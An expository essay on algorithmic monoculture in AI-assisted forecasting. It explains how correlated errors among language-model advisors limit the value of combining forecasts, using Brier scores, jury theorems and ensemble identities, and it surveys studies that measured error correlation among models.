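# When many people rely on similar AI advisors: the value of contrarian judgment

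## The argument and the terms it needs

Contrarian judgment is a choice or forecast that departs from the one most other people make. It has long interested gamblers, investors and people who run committees, because a crowd can be wrong together. When many people take advice from a few AI models that make similar mistakes, those people may make similar mistakes too. The wider condition, in which many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, is usually called algorithmic monoculture. A judgment that departs from the shared advice might then be worth more than it used to be, either to the person who makes it or to a group that draws on many people's judgments.

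### Ten people and one model

Suppose ten people must each choose between two options, A and B, exactly one of which will turn out right. Nothing known beforehand favours either. Eight of them ask the same AI model, which is right on 70% of questions like this one. It answers A, and all eight choose A.

The eight choices are one answer repeated, so the chance that A is right is still 70%. An onlooker who does not know where the choices came from will find them impressive. If eight advisors were each right 70% of the time, erred independently and all said A, then A would be right about 99.9% of the time, by the formula for unanimous panels in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). The onlooker cannot tell from the choices alone that they were not independent. As Sasahara and colleagues note, a panel that is unanimously wrong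 looks exactly like one that is unanimously right, and when advisors make similar errors, the unanimously wrong panel turns up more often than independence would predict.

If a ninth person asks the same model and gets the same answer, their opinion adds no evidence, and the chance that A is right stays at 70%. Their opinion does add evidence if they work from separate evidence, are also right 70% of the time, and err independently of the model. The model's answer alone puts the odds on A at 7 to 3. If the ninth person also says A, the odds rise to 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the ninth person says B, the odds fall to even, because that one independent opinion counts as much as the eight that came from the model.

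In an intermediate case, the ninth person asks a different company's model. If the two models tend to fail on the same questions, the second answer adds some information, but less than a separate opinion would. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, calls models that are very close in this way "a single oracle with noise". More generally, forecasts that tend to err together provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this point to statistical work of the 1980s.

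### Forecasts, scores and pools

An AI advisor is a language model that someone consults for a forecast, a pick or a recommendation. People who distrust a single answer may consult several models or ask one model the same question several times.

In the simplest case, a forecast is a probability *p* between 0 and 1 that an event will happen by a set date. The outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens by then and 0 if it does not. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train language models on questions of this form, such as whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was ending or suspending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports.

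The Brier score of a forecast is (*p* − *y*)², the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared gap for rain to the squared gap for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

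Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they thought. Rules with this property are now called proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and as strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. Someone who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 0.9 instead, perhaps to look bold, they expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Other people's forecasts do not enter the calculation, so a forecaster scored this way has no reason to differ from the crowd for its own sake.

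Error correlation measures how closely two forecasters' errors rise and fall together over many questions. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens has an error of −0.3. Spiro uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of these errors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the errors have no linear relation.

Luck in the outcomes also contributes to this measure. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give a probability of 0.7 for heads on every toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Both have errors of −0.3 on every head and 0.7 on every tail, so their error correlation is 1, even though neither has misread the evidence. A better forecaster could not reduce this part of the error, but could correct shared judgment error, which comes from misreading the evidence in the same way.

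Some rewards depend on what other people choose. In a parimutuel pool, those who backed the winner share all the money staked, minus the takeout, which is the fraction of the pool that the operator keeps. Each unit of money bet on the winning horse therefore pays more when that horse's share of the pool is smaller. The *Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978*, in the U.S. Code, describes bettors in such a system as wagering "with each other and not against the operator". The Japan Racing Association takes 20% of the win bets that Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) study in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*.

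### Contrarian is not the same as independent

In models of how opinions spread, "contrarian" has a narrower meaning than the one above. Sznajd-Weron (2011) explains in *Phase transition in the Sznajd model with independence* that it means anticonformity, which *The impact of anticonformity on the diffusion of innovation* (2025) describes as a deliberate choice to act against the majority. The broader meaning leaves motive out, which is convenient because motives are hard to observe. In an example from *Generalized Independence in the q-Voter Model* (Abramiuk and Sznajd-Weron, 2020), experimenters have a group of confederates all recommend option B to a subject, who chooses A. The subject may have ignored the group or reacted against it. Asking for the subject's preference beforehand helps distinguish the two, but not conclusively. The motive doesn't affect the payout in a betting pool, but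 it matters much more to a committee that hopes to learn something from the subject's choice.

An independent judgment is one that a person forms without looking at what others have chosen. It may well agree with the majority. *Conformity in numbers* (Nyczka, Byrka and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate term, congruence, for people who held the group's opinion before they met the group and still hold it afterwards. In the case of the ten people, a ninth person who studies the evidence alone and arrives at A is independent without being contrarian, and that agreement produced the rise from 70% to 84%. Someone who picks B only because everyone else picked A is contrarian but has no information about the question.

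The eight people who asked the model may never have met, and each may have decided in private without knowing what the others were doing. They judged independently in the everyday sense, but their errors are identical because they all consulted the same model. Keeping people from seeing one another's answers is the traditional way to protect a crowd from copying, but it doesn't prevent errors that come from a source they all consult.

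Dissent, in the strict sense, is voiced disagreement. Sunstein (2002), in *Conformity and Dissent*, regards silence as the most serious harm of conformity, because people who follow others do not disclose what they know and society loses that information. A bettor who quietly backs a long shot departs from the crowd without explaining why. In the phrase "gain from dissent", however, the word usefully covers silent departures as well as spoken ones.

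The remaining term is noise, which is variation that carries no information about the answer. A person who answers by flipping a coin will disagree with the eight about half the time. This widens the range of opinion in the room, but a B from the coin leaves the chance of A at 70%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring weakly correlated errors, not just spread among the estimates, in its definition of diversity. But the coin's errors are also unrelated to the model's, so an opinion needs some accuracy of its own, as well as different errors, to be worth adding.

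### Who gains

Dissent can offer a private gain, a group gain, or both. The private gain is what the dissenter expects to earn by departing from the common choice. The group gain is how much more accurate a combined judgment becomes when it includes the dissenter's view.

A contrarian can gain privately without helping the group. Suppose the ten people each put £10 into a betting pool with a 20% takeout, which leaves £80 for the winners. Nine back A, whose true chance of winning is 70%. The tenth knows nothing about the question and backs B because nobody else has. If A wins, the nine get back about £8.89 each, less than they staked. If B wins, the tenth person takes the whole £80, so the expected return on the £10 bet is 0.3 × £80 = £24. Joining the others on A would have an expected return of £5.60. A pool of only ten bettors is an extreme case, but the bet on B is a good one even though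 it adds no information about A or B. A majority vote of the ten would pick A with or without it.

A group gain with no private gain needs a different kind of pay. Say that a firm employs ten analysts and pays each of them by the Brier score of his or her own forecasts. Nine pass on the forecasts of the same AI advisor and the tenth works alone. The firm asks about two events, both of which later happen:

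| | First event | Second event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine who use the advisor | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.185 |
| The tenth analyst | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.185 |
| Average of the two views | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.1225 |

The tenth analyst earns the same as the other nine and would have earned the same by copying them. The firm does about a third better because it knows where the nine forecasts came from and counts them as one. If it simply averaged all ten, its score would be 0.1625, which is still better than 0.185 but loses most of the improvement.

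Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, also separate individual reward from group accuracy in their model. Many factors jointly decide an outcome. Each agent watches one factor, votes according to what it shows, and tends over time to switch to factors watched by better-rewarded agents. Mann and Helbing compare three ways of rewarding agents who vote correctly: a fixed reward, a fixed pot shared among all correct voters, and a reward given only when fewer than half of the other agents were also right. Group accuracy is the probability that the combined vote is correct. Separating it from reward makes it possible to check whether a given reward rule leads agents who pursue their own reward to watch the factors that the group is missing.

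### The argument in five premises

The case for contrarian judgment under shared AI advice runs as follows:

1. Many people consult a few AI models.
2. Those models err alike.
3. The people who consult them follow their advice.
4. Either rewards fall as more people make the same choice, or a group combines its members' judgments.
5. The dissenter's choice is good enough that its rarity outweighs any loss of accuracy.

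If all five premises hold, someone gains when a person departs from the shared advice. Who gains depends on which half of the fourth premise is true. The dissenter gains if the reward shrinks as more people make the same choice, and the group gains if it pools its members' views.

The closest published argument to this one is Spiro's, which has three conditions: language models have systematic forecasting biases, the biases are correlated across models, and human decision makers absorb them. These correspond roughly to the second and third premises, and Spiro more or less treats the first premise as background. Spiro concludes with a warning that crowds may lose their accuracy, but giving anyone a reason to act differently also requires the fourth and fifth premises.

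Each premise can be false even if the others are true. People might use AI every day but not ask it about the question at hand, or they might be divided among many dissimilar systems. Two popular models might make mistakes on different questions, in which case each model's users would already provide the disagreement missing among the other's. People might ask for advice and then ignore it, or accept it only when it matches what they already believed.

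The fourth premise fails in many ordinary decisions. For example, someone who asks a model whether a mole needs a doctor's attention has no pool to share and no committee to inform. An answer that differs from the one other patients received is worth having only if it is more accurate for this patient.

On the fifth premise, an accurate view is harder to find than a rare one. In the ten-person pool, the lone backer of B breaks even if B wins one time in eight and loses money on average if B wins less often, even though no one else bet on B. Likewise, if the firm's tenth analyst had given both events a probability of 0.1, averaging that view with the advisor's would have worsened the firm's Brier score from 0.185 to about 0.41.

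## What correlated errors do to a combined forecast

Ten people's forecasts are equivalent to one forecast if they all repeat one model's answer, and to ten independent forecasts if they work separately, each from their own evidence. Most groups fall somewhere in between. The correlation between their errors determines where they fall and how much they can gain from one more opinion.

### Averaging forecasts that err together

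Suppose *N* people forecast the next day's temperature every day, and someone averages their forecasts. Each person is unbiased, so their errors average to zero in the long run. Each person's errors have variance *s*², which for an unbiased forecaster is the average squared error, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*.

The error of the average forecast is the average of the *N* errors. To find its variance, add up the *N* variances, each equal to *s*², and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances between one person's errors and another's, each equal to *rs*². Then divide by *N*²:

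variance of the average = [*Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*²] / *N*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

If *r* is zero, the variance of the average forecast's error is *s*²/*N*, which keeps falling as more people join. If *r* is positive, each person's error behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance *rs*², and an individual part, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². The individual parts tend to cancel out in the average, but the shared part remains however many people join.

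The effective number of forecasters is how many independent forecasters, each with variance *s*², would be as accurate together as the correlated group. The average of *k* independent forecasts has variance *s*²/*k*. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for *k* gives

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

which rises towards 1/*r* as *N* grows but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling |
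|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of 0.7, ten forecasters count as about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of them can count as more than 1.43. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured about this correlation among copies of one small language model in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Even at a correlation of 0.1, ten forecasters count as just over five independent ones, and thousands count as fewer than ten.

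Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose estimation errors have a joint distribution, especially a normal one. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". With dependence, the value of each further source to a decision maker can fall rapidly, and even an unlimited number of sources can leave the decision maker considerably worse off than knowing the truth would. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a note in the same journal, called their result "surprising" in its subtitle and set out to explain it intuitively.

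### Shared bias and shared luck

The formulas above assume that nobody is biased. If every forecast runs too warm by the same amount *b*, the average squared error of the combined forecast becomes

*b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

and averaging does nothing to the *b*². Say the forecasts all run half a degree warm, the variance is 1 and the errors are otherwise independent. One forecaster then has an average squared error of 1.25, ten together have 0.35, and a thousand have 0.251. The last figure is almost all bias.

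The error correlation doesn't reveal this problem, because calculating it means subtracting each forecaster's average error. A constant bias therefore drops out, and these forecasters' errors would have a correlation of zero. A constant bias is easy to correct with a record of past forecasts. A bias that changes from question to question is harder to correct, but it does show up in the correlation.

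With probability forecasts, the correlation between errors also reflects chance in the outcomes, as in the biased coin example, and this can make a group look worse than it is. For example, ten forecasters might assess a long series of events, each with a true probability of 70%. For each event, each forecaster is equally likely to say 0.6 or 0.8, independently of the others. Their misjudgments are unrelated, yet their errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, have a correlation of about 0.95, so the formula gives an effective number of only 1.04.

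That number correctly describes their Brier scores, and averaging their forecasts improves the score only from 0.22 to 0.211. But of the original 0.22, 0.21 is due to luck and only 0.01 to misjudgment, and averaging removes nine tenths of the misjudgment. A high correlation between probability forecasters is therefore a concern only to the extent that it reflects shared errors of judgment.

### What an outsider adds

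In the temperature example, suppose that ten forecasters each have an error variance of 1. An outsider is less accurate, with an error variance of 2, but the outsider's errors are independent of theirs. Should the group include the outsider's forecast?

The ten's average has variance *V* and the outsider's forecast has variance *v*. When two forecasts have independent errors, the most accurate combination weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. The outsider's weight is *V*/(*V* + *v*), the ten share the rest equally, and the combined forecast has variance *Vv*/(*V* + *v*). The alternative is to add an eleventh peer with the same accuracy and correlation as the ten.

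| | Ten with errors correlated at 0.7 | Ten with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the ten | 0.730 | 0.100 |
| After adding an eleventh peer | 0.727 | 0.091 |
| After adding the outsider, best weights | 0.535 | 0.095 |
| After adding the outsider, equal weights | 0.620 | 0.099 |
| Best weight on the outsider | 26.7% | 4.8% |
| Best weight on each of the ten | 7.3% | 9.5% |

If the ten forecasters' errors are correlated, adding the outsider cuts the combined forecast's error variance by more than a quarter, while adding the eleventh peer barely changes it. The best combination then gives the outsider more than three times the weight of anyone else, even though the outsider is the least accurate person in the group. If the ten forecasters' errors are independent, adding the eleventh peer helps more, and the outsider should get only a small weight. The value of a poor but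 different forecaster therefore depends on how correlated the others' errors are.

The outsider can be the better choice even when the crowd is only slightly correlated. With these variances and the best weights, the outsider helps more than an eleventh peer once the correlation among the ten exceeds about 0.04. At a correlation of 0.7, an eleventh peer adds so little that even an independent outsider with an error variance of 190 would help slightly more, although the best weight on such an erratic forecast is below half a percent.

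The best weights depend on variances and correlations that the group has to estimate from past forecasts, and it may have few of those. Equal weights are a cautious alternative, and in the correlated group they still achieve more than half of the available improvement. But with equal weights, adding an independent outsider to the ten correlated forecasters improves the combined forecast only if the outsider's error variance is below about 15.

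An outsider's errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the outsider probably reads the same news as everyone else. If the outsider's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each of the ten, the best combination has an error variance of 0.68 instead of 0.53. At a correlation of about 0.52, the best weight on the outsider's forecast is zero, even though the outsider's errors are still less correlated with those of the ten than the ten's are with one another. To be worth including, an inaccurate forecaster needs errors that are much less correlated with the group's than an accurate forecaster does.

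In larger groups, differences between members' errors matter more relative to individual accuracy. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models several types of forecaster, where members of a type are equally accurate and their errors are more closely related to one another's than to those of other types. In small groups the most accurate type should be in the majority, but in large groups the type whose members' errors covary least should dominate. In the temperature example, someone who can consult only one person should choose one of the ten, with a variance of 1, over the outsider. But the average of three independent outsiders has a variance of 0.67, while the average of the correlated forecasters can't fall below 0.7, however many are consulted. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, which also allows for biased members, finds that diversity trades off linearly with accuracy in large groups.

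### Majority votes

Many groups vote instead of averaging. The classic result about voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. With eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

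Real voters rarely meet the second condition, even in a secret ballot. According to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared evidence, concepts and methods usually make voters' errors positively correlated. The entry presents a more realistic version of the theorem, in which shared circumstances sometimes mislead people. Larger groups are still more accurate in this version, but their accuracy can't rise above the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If the shared evidence misleads most people on a fifth of questions and helps them on the rest, even a very large electorate will be wrong a fifth of the time.

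In a 1980s model by Boland and colleagues, each voter copies an outside opinion leader with probability *c* and otherwise judges alone. Suppose the leader is an AI advisor that is right 70% of the time, as is each voter when judging alone. When the advisor is wrong, a voter gets the right answer only by not copying it and then judging correctly, which has probability 0.7(1 − *c*). This is below one half if *c* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. The majority of a very large electorate is then right whenever the advisor is right and wrong whenever it is wrong, so it is exactly as accurate as the advisor, even if voters think for themselves most of the time. With *c* at one half, a group of eleven is right about 74% of the time, slightly more often than the very large electorate.

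*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the opinion-leader model into covariances and correlation coefficients, so that results about either can be applied to the other. When the leader and the voters are equally accurate, as here, the correlation between two votes is *c*². The threshold of 2/7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08.

Ladha proved a more general result in 1992, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate. For *n* voters with an average chance *p* of being right, let *d* = *n*(*p* − ½), which is how far the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group. Let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes, including all the covariances between voters. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right with probability at least

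*d*² / (σ² + *d*²)

Positive correlations raise σ² and weaken this guarantee, while negative correlations strengthen it. When all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, the bound depends on group size only through the effective number, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For a very large group of voters who are right 70% of the time, the bound guarantees a majority more reliable than a single voter only if the correlation is below about 0.08. The opinion-leader model has the same threshold, so Ladha's condition is not overcautious in this case.

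Above the threshold, a majority may still do well. According to the literature review in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), Kaniovski showed in 2010 that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy. Majority accuracy also depends on whether voters fail all at once or in smaller clusters, which pairwise correlations don't determine.

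Negatively correlated errors can make a group far more accurate than its members. Arrhenius and Markström describe an extreme case in which only a bare majority of voters is right on each question. With three voters, two are right each time, and the three take equal turns being wrong. The majority is therefore always right, even though each voter is right only two thirds of the time.

Correlated errors are not a reason to recruit people who oppose whatever they hear. Braha and de Aguiar model voters who have no evidence of their own. A few committed leaders hold fixed views, some right and some wrong, and the other voters repeatedly meet someone at random and adopt either that person's view or the opposite one. As the electorate grows, any persistent habit of opposing drives the accuracy of both the individual voter and the majority towards 50%, the same as a coin toss. In simulations, networks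 dominated by a few hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly heard from their neighbours, which preserved a larger effective number of judgments.

### Disagreement and accuracy

The formulas so far describe long-run averages. An identity from machine learning applies to every single question, whatever the biases and correlations. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged:

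squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − spread of their forecasts

The spread is the average squared difference between the members' forecasts and the group's forecast. The identity follows from writing each member's error as the member's difference from the group's forecast plus the group's error, then squaring and averaging. The cross terms vanish because the members' differences from their average sum to zero.

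The firm's AI advisor gave a probability of 0.9 to an event that happened, and the analyst working alone gave it 0.4. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.185. Their combined forecast is 0.65, which is 0.25 away from each of them, so the spread is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error leaves 0.1225, the squared error of the combined forecast.

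A group forecast is therefore never worse than its average member, and it is better whenever the members disagree. It can still be worse than the best member, as it is here.

By the identity, disagreement improves the combined forecast only if it raises the average spread more than the average member's squared error. Krogh and Vedelsby write, "We want the networks to disagree!" but add that the individual errors should not increase. The analyst who gives 0.1 to both of the firm's events violates that condition, raising the average spread from 0.0625 to about 0.09 but the average member's squared error from 0.185 to about 0.50. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

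Anyone can calculate the spread before the outcome is known, but it is a limited guide to how much to trust a group. A large spread shows that the members make large errors on average, because the group's squared error cannot be negative. A small spread is much less informative, because strongly biased networks tend to agree with one another, as Krogh and Vedelsby observe, and averaging them then gains almost nothing.

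### A test with AI forecasters

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested how far these ideas apply to language models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. One was whether Discord would announce plans to go public before July 2025. Five models answered the questions, using the same procedure for gathering evidence and producing a forecast. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 were general-purpose models. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open model with extra training on other forecasting questions.

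Aitchison and colleagues then asked which team of models is best for producing five forecasts per question. With at most three forecasts from any one model, there are 101 possible teams. They averaged each team's forecasts and scored the result on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

The best team took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure how much each member mattered, Aitchison and colleagues compared this team with the best team that excluded that member:

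| Model excluded | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Removing Grok 4 hurt the combined forecast much more than removing any other model, even though Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster alone. Its forecasts differed from Gemini 3 Pro's more than GPT-5's or Kimi K2.5's did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other. Combining just those two gained at most about 0.6 points over the better one, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

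These results fit the theory well, but they are weak evidence about the particular models. Aitchison and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and with only 113 questions from one tournament, chance could have had a large effect on the results. They consider the ranking of contributions robust and the sizes only indicative, but without intervals it is hard to know whether even the ranking would hold on new questions. They also used the same questions to choose the best team and to measure how much worse it did without each member, which favours any model that happened to do well on them. All four work for Mantic, a London forecasting company, and so have a commercial interest in showing that a well-chosen mix beats a single off-the-shelf model.

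The five models' individual scores were also within a few points of one another, so the team lost very little accuracy by including Grok 4. The experiment supports choosing the more distinctive of two similarly good forecasters. It doesn't test the harder case of an outsider with twice the error variance of everyone else.

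## How alike AI advisors are when they are wrong

The most direct evidence that popular AI models make similar errors comes from Spiro, who gave the same 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions from Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The answers became known between January 2019 and December 2025, and each question had attracted at least 20 human forecasters. The models received each question's title and background and had to reply with only a probability.

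The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of about 0.74 and 0.75, for an average of 0.77. By the standard formula, three forecasters with that average error correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). Someone who consults all three companies' models therefore gains little over someone who consults one. The models' probabilities were also too high, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A constant bias does not affect the correlation, so this is an additional shared error.

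Many of the questions were older than the models, which may have picked up the answers in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right answer with more than 95% confidence. That rule caught 154 questions. Without them the average correlation was 0.78, so answers that all three models had memorised don't explain the result. They do affect the Brier scores:

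| | All 568 questions | Without the 154 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so two of the three models barely beat that on the remaining questions. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because the rule removes easy questions along with leaked ones. The community's Brier score on the flagged questions was about 0.04, so people found them easy too. The rule also keeps any question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen.

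Questions that resolved after a model's training data ended are a cleaner test, because the model can't have seen the answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven compared 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on prediction-market questions. The big commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than small ones that run on a personal computer, but the gap was 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. On those questions, a simple weighted combination of the 15 models beat every single model, so their errors can't have been identical.

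### Luck that every forecaster shares

The main objection to the 0.77 figure is that it includes the luck of the outcome, which all forecasters share, as in the earlier biased coin example.

Suppose every event in a series has a true chance of about 18% or 82%, so luck contributes a variance of 0.15 to each forecaster's error. Each forecaster's judgment is typically off by 20 percentage points, which adds a variance of 0.04, and no two forecasters' misjudgments are related. Each forecaster's error then has a total variance of 0.19, of which 0.15 comes from luck that affects them all, so the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.15/0.19, or 0.79. That is slightly higher than Spiro's figure, although these forecasters share no misjudgment. If they improve until their judgment is typically off by only 10 points, the correlation rises to 0.94. Measured this way, good forecasters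 look more alike than bad ones only because luck makes up more of their remaining error.

Spiro's numbers limit this objection. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions. That score includes both luck and the community's misjudgment, so luck accounts for at most 0.084. Leaving out their constant lean, the three models' errors had an average variance of about 0.16. If the models shared only luck, their errors would have a correlation of at most about 0.52. The actual correlation was 0.77, so their misjudgments must also be correlated, at about 0.5 or more. Considering misjudgment alone, the three models would then be equivalent to at most one and a half independent forecasters.

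This estimate is rough because it assumes that misjudgment and luck are unrelated, which is false wherever a model has seen the answer. It also counts ignorance as misjudgment. Metaculus forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, but the models got only the background text. Three models that missed the same news would make similar errors without having misread anything, and a search tool might prevent some of those errors. Still, luck seems unlikely to account for the whole correlation.

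The comparison with people is much weaker. Spiro puts the usual error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, and concludes that the models' figure is three to five times as high. Spiro doesn't explain how the human figure was measured, and the method was very probably different. People forecasting the same event share the luck of its outcome, just as models do, and this raises their error correlation even when their misjudgments are unrelated. In the example with the 18% and 82% events, two such people would have an error correlation as low as 0.3 only if their judgment variance reached 0.35. Their Brier scores would then be 0.50, twice as bad as always answering 50%.

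Spiro's study shows that three models made similar errors, but not that their errors were more alike than three people's would have been, because Spiro used only the community's combined forecast. A fair comparison would calculate the same correlations for individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

### How good AI forecasters are now

Spiro's models are old by late-2026 standards, and AI forecasters have improved a lot since. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems on the benchmark are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the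 forecasts of several models.

The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

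Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions at the same time. Its tournaments pit a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasting systems that usually run on commercial models. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant.

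Individual professionals still have a small edge over individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

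These results matter for the dissenter in two ways. An advisor as good as a professional leaves less misjudgment to correct. Newer models' errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, should also be more highly correlated, even if the models think no more alike. Comparing their forecasts with one another, without the outcomes, is a better way to tell whether newer models are converging. By that measure, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were close together in the test by Aitchison and colleagues, although sharing one research procedure probably made them more alike than if each had done its own search.

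Repeated answers from one current model differ even less. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool, which improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. By the formula for averages, this implies an error correlation of about 0.93 between runs, counting chance in how events turned out as part of the error. Ten runs already remove nine tenths of the variance between runs, so an unlimited number would lower the score only to about 0.141. Repetition seems to help weak models more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment in which taking the median of 30 attempts at an estimation problem greatly improved weak models' results but did not improve the strongest model's.

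Adding different bots doesn't help indefinitely either. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the bots further down the ranking. That is surely part of the reason, but how much the bots' shared errors contributed can't be determined from the results.

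AI systems can make similar forecasts because they are given the same information, however companies trained them. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of the entrants with enough resolved market questions scored worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it. An entrant that stays close to the price gets a respectable score and resembles every other entrant that does the same. The results on market questions are therefore a poor guide to how well AI systems would forecast without the market price, and to how similar their forecasts would be.

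### Picking the same wrong answer

Exam questions have fixed answers, so they avoid the problem of luck. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used records from two public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

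| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if picked at random | 33% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than random picking would produce, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company has publicly described any connection between them.

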